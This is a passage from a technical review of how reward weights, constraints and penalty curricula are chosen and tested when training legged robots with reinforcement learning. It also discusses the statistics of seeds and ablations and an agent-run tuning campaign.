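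To fix this, they recorded 3,000 situations that the old policy had met, along with the action it would choose in each without random noise. They then trained the new policy with the new reward and a penalty for departing from those actions. The new policy kept stepping, and the real robot moved much more smoothly.

They fixed low steps the same way, by penalising any foot lift below 20 cm. The earlier policies lifted the feet by up to 10 cm, and the new policy learned to lift them by up to 20 cm. The real Cassie also recovered after stepping on boards placed in its path. Each new reward could be short because the recorded actions preserved the rest of the behaviour. The engineer still has to choose one weight, which sets how strongly training holds the policy to its old actions.

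### Two days or several months

Hwangbo and colleagues report that someone with a good understanding of the task and of reinforcement learning needed about two days to design and tune the cost function and starting conditions for their ANYmal walking policies. The policy for getting up after a fall took about a week. According to Kim and colleagues, reward engineering for legged robots often takes several months. Jemin Hwangbo, the first author of the earlier paper, is also the last author of the later one, so a difference in skill between research groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

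The estimates probably cover different amounts of work. The two-day estimate covers policies for one robot, tuned entirely in simulation. Kim and colleagues give theirs after reviewing controllers that cross rocky hills and soft sand, and they include the work of inventing the reward terms as well as setting the weights. They wanted a method that works across robots, since the usual tuning has to start again when the robot changes.

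Tuning also takes longer when the engineer is stricter about the motion. In Hwangbo and colleagues' recovery task, getting the robot to stand up was as simple as the other tasks. Most of the extra time went into preventing hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts, which are hard to express as cost terms. The person who trained this policy also had no earlier experience with a real robot.

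Computing time explains little of the gap. Hwangbo and colleagues could process a quarter of a billion steps in about four hours, and none of their training sessions took more than eleven. Two days is therefore enough time for four to twelve consecutive runs. Fixing three faults in the toy task took nine runs, or three per fault. At that rate, with three-hour runs, fixing twenty faults would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. If tuning takes months, either the runs are much longer or most of the time goes to other work, such as deciding what to measure, undoing side effects and testing on hardware.

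Neither number comes from a timed study, and each suits its paper's argument. Hwangbo and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with hand-built controllers that take months to develop, and Kim and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most reward tuning. Two days is believable for an expert with a familiar robot and a modest task, as is several months for a new robot that has to walk well outdoors.

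### Limits in place of weights

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues replace most penalties with constraints. The engineer sets a limit on foot slip, such as an average of 0.1 m/s, instead of giving it a weight. The learning algorithm then adds a barrier that becomes very steep as the policy approaches the limit. The engineer no longer has to guess how heavily to weigh slip against velocity reward.

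On the toy task, three limits fixed the three faults in three runs. The final policy had a slip of 0.09 m/s and a velocity reward of 0.92, compared with 0.12 m/s and 0.87 after nine runs of weight tuning. This comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its inventors wrote both scenarios and started each limit at a value that worked.

The evidence from full-sized problems is stronger. Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with only three reward terms, and tested the method in simulation and on real hardware. On Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, their method and a conventional reward produced almost the same velocity error in one comparison, 0.367 and 0.359, with similar torque. They had to give the velocity term an exponential kernel and adjust its weight to get this result, so some reward tuning remained. Limits also work best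 for quantities with a known acceptable value, such as a joint's range, which is in the robot's description file. They work less well for qualities such as how stiff a walk looks, which have no listed value.

### Testing a reward before training

Much of the cost of the loop comes from having to train a policy to find out what a set of weights does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no new training. A person ranks some recorded runs from best to worst. The program then calculates the return of each run under the proposed reward and counts how often the two rankings agree. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

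σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

Their example is a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A reckless driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks reckless driving above staying parked. Most people would reverse those two. The four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches the person's on five and differs on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the return for a crash is lowered below −90, staying parked ranks above reckless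 driving and the score rises to 1, which shows that the change has fixed the problem.

When the reward is a weighted sum, checking a new set of weights takes very little compute. The program adds up each term once for every recording, and each new set of weights then requires only a few multiplications.

A good score doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, and two rewards with perfect scores could train robots to behave very differently. The score covers only the recorded behaviour, and a new policy may find a way of moving that nobody ranked. The score also ignores the overall scale of the weights, which can affect how well PPO learns.

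In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for a toy task in which an agent on a 4 × 4 grid looks for food and water. They saw 12 recordings that the researchers had ranked by the task metric. Without the score, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the score they did so 93% of the time, and with an additional plot of the rankings 95%. They also reported a lower mental workload. They seemed to finish faster, but the difference was not statistically significant and left out the time to rank the recordings.

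Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than setting weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026). One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of recordings. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to each pair, and six also saw the score.

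The researchers then trained agents on each practitioner's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had seen the score and in 20% when they had not (p = 0.042). Practitioners with the score reported a 30% lower workload, though they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. At three hours of training per change, 44 changes would take five and a half days, so quick feedback matters even if it barely reduces the number of changes.

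The groups were very small. The five people without the score averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. One more success would have doubled that average. Agents trained with the game's standard reward landed on the pad every time, so even the weights chosen by people with the score did worse than the existing ones.

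In the 2026 paper, a program can also set the weights from the same comparisons, so the person only has to judge recordings. The method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function that the program can improve step by step. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with these weights landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 63% for weights set by people who had the score. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC raised the weight for progress along the track from the default of 1 to 7 and cut the average lap time from 276 to 271 seconds. Neither study used a physical robot or a walking task.

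### One reward per environment

Weights also have to work in more than one environment, and changing them to fix the robot's behaviour in one can break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combines them.

Averaging the weights would be a poor way to do this. Imagine a robot arm that should avoid both a vase and a person's head. In a room with no person, the designer can give the head any weight at all without changing the motion, so that number contains no information. The algorithm looks at the motion that each reward produces instead. It assumes that this motion is nearly the best one under the true reward, in the environment for which the designer wrote it:

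P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting motion)

The constant β expresses how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities across all the environments, and by any prior belief about the weights, shows which true rewards fit everything the designer wrote. The robot then plans with the average of those rewards.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated seven-jointed Jaco arm with four weights. A motion planner controlled the arm, without any reinforcement learning. The participants were online workers, who adjusted sliders until the robot's path matched one shown to them. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average than finding one reward for all environments at once. It also lowered regret in new environments by 70%, where regret is how far a motion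 falls short of the best possible one under the true reward.

In further grid-world tests, separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the two methods performed about the same, because the designer had to balance all five features each time with either method. Separate rewards also saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

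The method would offer little advantage for walking robots. Torque, joint acceleration and velocity error occur on every terrain, so splitting the problem by terrain would rarely reduce the number of weights to consider at once. The method also needs the best motion for each of many candidate rewards. A planner can compute these motions quickly, but PPO would need a separate training run for each reward. The method fits manipulation better, especially where different rooms contain different objects and a planner is already available.

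## How much does the learned gait change when a weight changes?

Researchers test the effect of a reward weight in two main ways. An ablation removes a reward term by setting its weight to zero, and shows whether the robot needs that term. A sensitivity test scales the weight, for example to a tenth and to ten times its usual value, and shows how carefully someone has to set it. Both tests need repeated runs with different random seeds, because a new seed alone can change the gait.

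### Telling a weight's effect from chance

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports that simulated humanoids trained with identical settings moved very differently from seed to seed. Some of these humanoids learned more slowly or had a lower final score, but others did equally well with different gaits. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) used 100 seeds on simulated locomotion tasks, and some produced inferior gaits. The paper concludes that the seed mattered about as much as the hyperparameters, though it tested a simpler learning method than PPO.

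A study from outside robotics compares the effect of changing weights with the variation between training seeds. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) trained a controller for heat-driven fluid flow and varied two smoothness weights tenfold in each direction. Heat transfer, the main measure, ranged from 1.851 to 1.914 across these changes and from 1.834 to 2.111 across three seeds with the weights left alone, so the seed changed the result more than the weights did. One weight still had a clear effect that is easy to miss in an overall score. As it rose a hundredfold, the roughness of the control pattern, which it targets, fell steadily from 0.729 to 0.245.

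A standard rule of thumb gives the number of seeds that a test needs:

n ≈ 16 · (s/d)²

Here n is the number of runs per setting, s is the standard deviation between seeds, and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. With n runs, a real difference of size d has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Reaching that chance takes 16 runs per setting when d equals s, and 64 when d is half of s.

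The number of test trials matters too. *PGTT* (2025), on four-legged robots that climb stairs, removed one reward term at a time. The success rate fell from 83.4% to 75.5% without the term for foot timing, and to 82.6% without a penalty on foot contact. Distinguishing the first drop from chance takes about 200 trials per policy, but the second would take nearly 18,000. Accounting for variation between training seeds would raise both numbers.

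### Removing terms, with twelve seeds

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) has one of the better ablations. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated Unitree Go2 on rough terrain, with a short reward made up of two velocity kernels and a penalty on mechanical power. Limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities replaced most other penalties. When the robot exceeds a limit, the training code cuts its present and future reward in proportion to the excess. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time, with 95% confidence intervals over 12 seeds. Cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance.

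| Variant | Velocity error (m/s) | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 3.11 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.5% |
| No energy penalty | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 3.72 ± 0.03 | 1.18 ± 0.06 | 0.9% |
| No limits | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 2.5 ± 0.04 | 1.53 ± 0.14 | 53.4% |
| Gait requirements added | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 2.65 ± 0.07 | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.9% |

Without the energy penalty, the robot bounded instead of trotting and used four times as much energy. The intervals for energy use are too far apart for chance to explain the change. Velocity error and terrain level both improved without the penalty, so someone judging by those two measures alone would have concluded that the penalty did harm. On the real robot, the bounding policy failed all five attempts at the hardest obstacle sequence, while the trotting policy succeeded in four of five.

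*Gait in Eight* (2025), which is about learning to walk directly on a robot, also found that its penalties had an effect that the speed measurement did not show. Adding them to the tracking terms halved the number of falls during training at the same target velocity.

The other rows show that the effect of the energy penalty depends on the rest of the set-up. When Kordos and colleagues added requirements for air time and foot contacts, the robot kept bounding even with the energy penalty. Without the limits, the robot had the highest cost of transport of all the set-ups, although the reward still penalised power. An ablation therefore measures a term's contribution alongside one particular set of other terms.

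Removing effort terms has had more extreme results in other studies. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), every policy trained without the energy term tapped its feet at high frequency. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues removed all 13 terms that regulate style, and their simulated A1 moved by vibrating its legs, too violently to try on hardware. Kordos and colleagues' robot probably bounded instead of vibrating because it still had limits on joint acceleration and on changes in the action.

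Kordos and colleagues also replaced the limits with ordinary penalties that shared one weight. They tested weights of 0.1, 10 and 50 with three seeds each, and only 10 produced a stable trot. The usable range therefore ends below five times the working value, but three settings are too few to locate its edges.

Some weights have much less effect. *PhySA* (2026) trained a humanoid with a reward that included an aesthetic score from a vision-language model, a program that can rate images. It compared weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for this score, using the same 30 seeds for both. The average difference was at most 0.17 standard deviations on each of five measures of behaviour, well within what chance would produce. Thirty pairs would probably have been enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

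The aesthetic score does have an influence. The insensitivity applies only to the full combination, which also contained a separate module that corrected physical faults. In a test with eight seeds that isolated the aesthetic score from this module, the score increased the roughness of the motion by 136%.

### Seventy experiments run by a software agent

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, describe an unusually long tuning campaign. A person set broad goals, and a software agent based on Anthropic's model Claude did most of the remaining work, which included reading logs, editing the reward, launching runs, stopping those that hung and choosing the next changes. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in 14 waves with a simulated DHAV1, a 12-joint quadruped, on rough terrain. It used a workstation with four graphics cards. Khandelwal and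 Gupta don't report the total computing time or cost, and they don't mention random seeds.

The agent spent most of the first six waves getting training to work at all. Softer penalties helped the robot explore, but the simulator kept freezing. The agent tried fewer parallel robots, different starting positions and larger memory buffers before it traced the freezes to terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes. It then switched to smoother terrain. In wave 7 it copied four reward terms from published code, including one for a diagonal gait and one for even air time across the feet. It also set heavy penalties, and the resulting policies collapsed immediately.

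Useful tuning began in wave 8, with moderate penalties. The table lists the main runs from then on. The tracking weights apply to linear velocity and turning rate. The velocity errors are presumably in m/s.

| Wave | Main setting or change | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Tracking 5.0/2.5, stronger gait term | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 9 | Tracking 7.0/3.5, gait 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
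| 10 | Gait 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| 10 | Height penalty −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| 11 | Gait 0.5, height −10, orientation −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 12 | Air-time variance −6 instead of −4 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Tracking 8.0/4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| 14 | Gait 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |
| 14 | Repeat of the best run from wave 12 | 153.4 | 0.263 |

Khandelwal and Gupta plot one curve per weight from these and other runs. They tried seven values of the gait weight from 0 to 2.5 and found the lowest error at 0.5. The penalties on height and orientation helped up to −10 but did harm at −12. Raising the tracking weights from 7.0/3.5 to 8.0/4.0 increased the total reward to 174.1, but also increased the velocity error from 0.263 to 0.282.

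The larger weights would have raised the reward by about this much even if the robot had moved exactly as before. Tracking makes up most of the total, and multiplying 153.4 by 8/7 gives 175.3.

The velocity errors are harder to interpret. Kordos and colleagues' interval of ±0.01 m/s over 12 seeds implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.016 m/s between seeds. If the DHAV1 runs vary similarly, the errors of two runs with identical weights would differ by 0.018 m/s on average. Confirming the change of 0.003 m/s from wave 11 to wave 12 would then take about 450 runs per setting, and confirming the increase of 0.019 m/s after raising the tracking weights would take about 11. These numbers are only a guide because the robots and tasks differ, but the campaign's gains would have to be many times larger for one run per setting to establish them.

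Khandelwal and Gupta say that five reproductions support their best result. They name only three runs, all with an error of 0.263, and the last one's total reward also matches the original to four digits. New seeds would almost certainly have produced some variation. The matching figures suggest that the agent repeated the same seed on different graphics cards, which tests whether the computation is repeatable but provides little evidence about the weights.

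Some comparisons also involve more than one change. The wave 8 run trained for 991 iterations and the wave 9 run for 2,000, so the drop in error from 0.29 to 0.27 may come from longer training rather than heavier tracking weights. Khandelwal and Gupta report the wave 9 error only to two decimal places, as 0.27, so halving the gait weight in wave 10 brought no clear gain. Picking the lowest error out of dozens of runs also favours lucky runs.

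The harm from heavy stability penalties also depends on the other weights. Height and orientation penalties of −10 were in the setting that collapsed in wave 7, but they are also in the best setting in wave 11. The wave 7 reward had weaker tracking terms and a contact-force penalty of −0.1, at least five times as large as any in the later sweep. So −10 is not a safe limit for the DHAV1 in general, let alone for other robots.

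Single runs can reveal failures as large as the collapse in wave 7, especially when related runs fail the same way. But they can't show that 0.5 is a better gait weight than 0.25 or 1.0. The campaign helps identify which settings to test again, with perhaps a dozen seeds for each of the few that seem to matter.

### Terms whose weight should not matter

Some rewards include terms whose weights, in theory, do not affect which policy is best. A potential-based term rewards the change in a quantity Φ, such as how upright the torso is, and has the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over a long episode, the discounted sum of this term approaches −Φ(first state), which the robot's actions cannot change, so changing the term's weight does not change the ranking of policies.

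Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested whether this holds in practice. They used PPO to train a simulated MIT Humanoid to run using ten leg joints. They tuned a basic reward of eight terms for velocity, smoothness, torque and safety, then kept it fixed. They then added three terms, for an upright torso, a target height and symmetrical legs, in either the ordinary direct form or the potential-based one. They compared the policies on the basic reward alone.

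All the versions reached similar performance at the tuned weights, with ten runs per case. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but the variance between its runs was 0.946, about half that of the direct version (1.905) and the basic reward (2.025).

The sensitivity test then varied the weight of one added term at a time, from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. Across this range, the potential-based terms gave much more consistent results than the direct terms. When a direct term had a large weight, the policy optimized that term and ran worse. The direct term for an upright torso harmed running the most, because a running robot needs to lean and sway.

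Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact form from the theory. They found that the discount factor γ inside the term made learning unstable, so they set it to 1 there while PPO kept its usual 0.99. The sum then no longer collapses completely. What remains, apart from the fixed starting value, is

(1 − 0.99) · (Φ₁ + 0.99·Φ₂ + 0.99²·Φ₃ + …)

where Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the values of Φ after each step. This is an ordinary direct reward with 1% of the weight. The height term had a weight of 1 in its potential-based form, which leaves a direct reward with a weight of 0.01. Even at ten times that, it is only 0.1, compared with 2 for the tuned direct version. Much of the robustness probably comes from this.

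The drawback of this robustness is that a weight that barely affects the outcome can't be used to control it. With a target height of 0.60 m, the direct version ran at an average of 0.596 m and the potential-based version at 0.639 m. If the robot has to fit under a table, the designer needs the direct form, with a weight that does affect height. The potential-based form suits terms that are only there to help the robot learn.

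Potential-based terms can change the learned gait even though they hardly change which policy is best. With the basic reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, and both versions of the added terms corrected this. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the inward stance helps the robot avoid falling sideways early in training and then persists. The potential-based terms presumably steered training away from that stance early on.

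### Sudden switches between gaits

The learned gait often changes gradually as a weight rises, but at some values a small change in the weight can switch the robot to another gait or make it stand still.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a minimal example: an agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position. The best policy is to go right if c is positive and left if it is negative. Raising c from 1 to 10 doesn't change the best policy, but moving it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it.

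The same thing can happen with a walking robot. Suppose the command is 0.5 m/s and the velocity term is the A1's kernel, with a weight of 1.5. Perfect walking earns 1.5, and standing still earns 0.55. Walking also incurs penalties of 0.8 and standing 0.2, all multiplied by a common factor m:

walking = 1.5 − 0.8m

standing = 0.55 − 0.2m

When the penalty multiplier m is 1.5, walking earns a reward of 0.30 and standing earns 0.25. At m = 1.7, walking earns 0.14 and standing earns 0.21. Raising the penalties by only 13% therefore lowers the best available reward from 0.30 to 0.21 and changes the speed that earns it from 0.5 m/s to zero.

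*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that if no single reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at a discount factor of 0.99. The best policy, however, can change abruptly wherever two options are nearly tied. The paper is about language models, but its proofs cover a much wider class of decision processes. Xu also shows that adding a bonus for randomness makes the policy change smoothly, though its actions become more random. PPO usually includes a small bonus of this kind. Kordos and colleagues set theirs to 0.001, which is probably too small to smooth the change much.

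Changing the weights can switch the learned behaviour from walking to standing still. *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* (2024) trained 64 policies for a four-legged robot that had to cross a series of gaps. The policies covered every combination of zero, low, medium and high weights on viability (roughly, staying clear of falls), cost of transport and peak contact force. At least 30 of them stood still for the whole episode. With a low viability weight, the robot walked only if the cost of transport weight was zero and the force weight was zero or low, and even then it stopped before the first gap. The best policy, with a high viability weight and low weights for the other two, crossed 99.25% of the gaps.

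An earlier version of the work, *DeepTransition* (2023), reports an even sharper contrast in a grid of 27 policies. With a high viability weight and medium weights for energy and force, the robot crossed 99.2% of the gaps. Doubling the energy weight from medium to high left it standing still. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though each combination had only one policy, because all six policies with a high energy weight and at least a medium viability weight stood still.

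Training can also settle on standing still even when walking would score higher. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, the robot first learned to stand still and only later moved forward. To learn to walk, the policy must first try clumsy steps that use energy and bring little reward for speed. A somewhat heavier energy penalty could keep it standing, so in practice the switch from walking to standing may come at a lower penalty weight than the one at which both score equally.

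Two moving gaits can also earn nearly the same return. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only for the speed of its torso, and it learned to drag itself along the ground. They then trained it again with the same reward, but took a quarter of the training data from a conventional controller that walked upright. Under each of two learning algorithms, the walker learned to walk upright with all five seeds and earned a return similar to that of the dragging gait. With returns this close, a light penalty on ground contact could be enough to make the walker learn the upright gait instead.

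One remedy is to scale the terms so that a wider range of weights works. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) notes that an energy weight has no influence if it is too small and spoils velocity tracking if it is too large. Its reward keeps the motion and energy terms each between 0 and 1 and adjusts the energy term for speed. With this scaling, a weight of 1 worked in all the paper's experiments.

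Averages over seeds are misleading near a switch between gaits. If three of five seeds walk at 0.5 m/s and two stand still, the mean speed is 0.3 m/s, although no robot walks at that speed. It is better to count how many seeds end in each gait, and to choose a weight far enough from the switch that all of them walk.

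## Why are penalty weights raised during training?

A robot can learn to stand still even when walking well would clearly earn more reward. Early in training it can only walk clumsily, and the penalties for that can outweigh the reward for walking. Many designers therefore start with small penalties and raise them as the robot improves.

### Why standing still wins early on

With the A1's velocity weight of 1.5, s² = 0.25 and a command of 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still receives 0.55 per step, as before. If a robot that is just learning to walk has a velocity error of 0.25 m/s, the velocity term gives it 1.17, but penalties for jerky steps and slipping feet might subtract 0.9, leaving 0.27. (The 0.9 is only an illustration, and the example ignores the small penalties for standing.) The robot receives twice as much for standing still, so training makes the clumsy steps less likely.

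A skilled walk with an error of 0.1 m/s and penalties of 0.6 would earn 0.84, more than either standing or the clumsy walk. But the policy improves by small changes, so it has to learn the clumsy walk first. If we multiply all the penalties by 0.3, the clumsy walk earns 1.17 − 0.27 = 0.90, more than standing. Any multiplier below about 0.68 has this effect. Clipping the total reward at zero would not help here, because the clumsy walk's total under full penalties is already positive, at 0.27.

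Faster commands reduce the reward for standing still but don't remove the problem, because the kernel is nearly flat far from the commanded speed. Under a command of 1 m/s, creeping forward at 0.1 m/s earns only 0.03 more reward than standing still, so an extra penalty of 0.04 for moving is enough to discourage it.

Starting with small penalties helps only if walking is still the best strategy once the penalties reach full size. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that earned its main reward for reaching a target at the end of the episode and received penalties throughout, which were larger while it walked. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. Waiting was a good strategy under those weights, so weaker penalties at the start would probably only have delayed it. Adding a small penalty for waiting far from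 the target fixed the problem. The reward also included a bonus for exploring, which the training code removed after a few iterations. Such a bonus encourages the robot to move without changing the penalties.

### Factors that rise with time

Hwangbo and colleagues found that low penalties on torque and joint speed gave ANYmal unnatural motions, while high ones made it stand. Their solution was to multiply the penalties by a curriculum factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes after every training iteration:

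kⱼ₊₁ = kⱼ^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k rises towards 1 but never passes it. After j iterations, k is 0.3 raised to the power 0.997ʲ. The table shows this factor, its effect on the clumsy walk in the example, and a linear schedule for comparison.

| Iteration | Factor k | Reward for the clumsy walk (standing earns 0.55) | Linear factor, 0 to 1 over 2,000 iterations |
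|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The clumsy walk starts to earn less reward than standing at about iteration 385. If the robot hasn't learned a better walk by then, it may go back to standing. Under the linear schedule in the last column, it would have until about iteration 1,370.

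The factor leaves the terms that define the task unchanged. For walking, Hwangbo and colleagues exempted the velocity terms and scaled those for torque, joint speed, foot clearance, foot slip, body orientation and smoothness. For getting up after a fall, they exempted body orientation, since being upright is the goal. They also used the factor to scale the random disturbances in the simulator.

They used the same two constants, a starting value and an exponent, in every training session. They recommend a starting value low enough to keep the robot from standing still, a problem that shows within the first hundred iterations, and an exponent that brings the factor to roughly 0.9 or more by the end of training. They suspect that many other steadily rising schedules would work about as well.

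A linear schedule is the obvious alternative to the power rule. It can start from zero, whereas zero raised to the power of 0.997 stays at zero. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose linearly from 0 to 1, after their robot, too, had learned to ignore its velocity command and stand still. A second factor, which rose more slowly, controlled the sensor noise, the variation in motor gains and the size of the velocity commands. They found that two separate factors worked better than one.

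Such schedules are still used for rewards with many terms. *Shape Your Body* (2026), for example, uses a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1 in a locomotion reward with 19 penalties. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises every penalty linearly from zero and says that this makes training less sensitive to the exact weights.

That is believable if the only question is whether the robot learns to walk at all. The final weights still determine how it walks, so someone has to choose the trade-off that a schedule helps the robot reach. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight on power loss and tested the finished policies at 1.5 m/s. Raising the weight from 0 to 4 cut the power from 17.7 to 10.2 W but increased the velocity error from 0.079 to 0.145 m/s. At a weight of 20, the power was 5.5 W and the error was 0.275 m/s.

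### Training with and without a schedule

Aractingi and colleagues also provide a direct comparison. They trained the simulated Solo12 in four ways, with three seeds each:

- with the penalty schedule, and with rough ground only at the end of training;
- without a curriculum;
- with the penalty schedule, but with rough ground from the start;
- with the velocity reward alone.

The first version reached the highest average reward, and its three runs reached similar final rewards. Without a curriculum, the robot learned more slowly, the runs differed more and the final reward was lower. The separate reward terms show that these policies kept their penalties low but followed the velocity command poorly, as expected if the robot avoids penalties by standing still.

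Solo12's reward gives an unusually high score for standing still. Its velocity kernel has a weight of 6 and s² = 1, so a robot that stands still under a command of 0.5 m/s collects 4.67 of the 6 points. Walking can add at most 1.33 points at that speed, and commands early in training are slow.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty schedule. The paper says only that the second version was trained without a curriculum, so it may also have faced rough ground from the start. Training on rough ground from the start led to poor velocity tracking even with the penalty schedule. The versions with a schedule also had higher rewards early in training, but this may be because a factor near zero nearly removes the penalties from the total. The final rewards are a fairer comparison because the factor has reached one by then.

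When trained with the velocity reward alone, the robot tracked its commanded velocity as well as it could but scored very badly on the penalty terms, so training has to include them at some point.

### Factors that depend on performance

A time-based schedule raises the penalties whether or not the robot is ready. Some recent projects raise them only when the robot performs well enough.

*OmniH2O* (2024), which trains a humanoid to copy a human operator, multiplies every negative reward by a common factor. This includes the penalty of 250 for ending an episode early. When the average episode lasts more than 120 steps, the code multiplies the factor by 1.0001. When the average drops below 40 steps, it multiplies the factor by 0.9999, so a robot that starts falling again gets smaller penalties. Between these thresholds, the factor stays the same. Each adjustment is small, so raising the factor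 from 0.05 to 1, for example, would take about 30,000 increases.

*GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to place their feet on a series of targets, raises penalties in much coarser steps. Completing at least 10 stages in an episode raises the curriculum level by one, and completing fewer than 5 lowers it. The factor on penalties for wrong or broken contacts starts at zero and rises by 0.25 with each level. The level also sets the terrain difficulty, so a robot that does well gets harder ground and heavier penalties together.

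A gate is useful only to the extent that its measure reflects progress on the task. Episode length would be a poor measure for a robot that follows velocity commands, because the robot can avoid falling by standing still. The resulting long episodes would open the gate and raise the penalties, which would favor standing still even more.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents a gate that failed in a similar way. It controlled the size of a simulated humanoid's leg-lifting motion, not the penalties, but the same mistake is easy to make when gating penalties. The motion grew whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 rad. The measured average was 0.06 to 0.07 rad, yet the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (1.03 rad), and the foot stayed on the ground. Averaging hid the failure because one joint out of ten that is off by 1.03 rad for 30% of the motion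 would add only 0.03 rad to the average.

The gate opened at all seven checks, as fast as its time limit allowed, so it worked exactly like a time-based schedule. Bora recommends counting how often a gate stays closed, and treating a gate that never does as untested. He also recommends using the largest error instead of the average, along with a direct measure of success, such as whether the foot has left the ground.

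A threshold can also be too strict. At one point, Bora's robot had to keep its foot in the air for 50% of the swing, although the foot was in the air for only about 30% of the swing in the reference motion at the size used. If a penalty gate had a threshold like that, the factor would never rise, and the robot would finish training with a small fraction of the penalty weights in the published table.

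### Reward gain adaptation

The schedules so far move all the penalties together. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, give each penalty its own changing weight, based on how close the robot is to a limit. Their method is called ROGER, for Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation. The engineer sets a limit τᵢ for each penalty, such as 0.2 rad of sideways tilt. The program estimates the current size Rᵢ of each penalty from recent episodes and calculates

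D = min(1, (R₁/τ₁)² + (R₂/τ₂)² + …)

The main reward gets a weight of 1 − D. The penalties share the remaining weight D in proportion to their values of (Rᵢ/τᵢ)².

Suppose that both limits are 0.2 rad and the estimates are 0.1 rad for sideways tilt (roll) and 0.05 rad for forward tilt (pitch). Squaring the ratio of each estimate to its limit gives weights of 0.25 for roll and about 0.06 for pitch, which leaves 0.69 for forward speed. If roll reaches 0.2 rad, speed has no weight and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. The same happens if roll is 0.16 rad and pitch is 0.12 rad, although both are below their limits, because the squared ratios (0.64 and 0.36) add up to 1.

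The estimate includes a safety margin of three standard deviations. The paper's formula subtracts this margin from the average, which is cautious only if the code stores penalties as negative numbers.

A robot that stands still hardly tilts, so ROGER gives its penalties almost no weight at first, and the robot is free to try moving. The weights rise as it walks faster and sways more. This resembles a curriculum without a set schedule, although the weights can also fall again, and can even change within a single stride.

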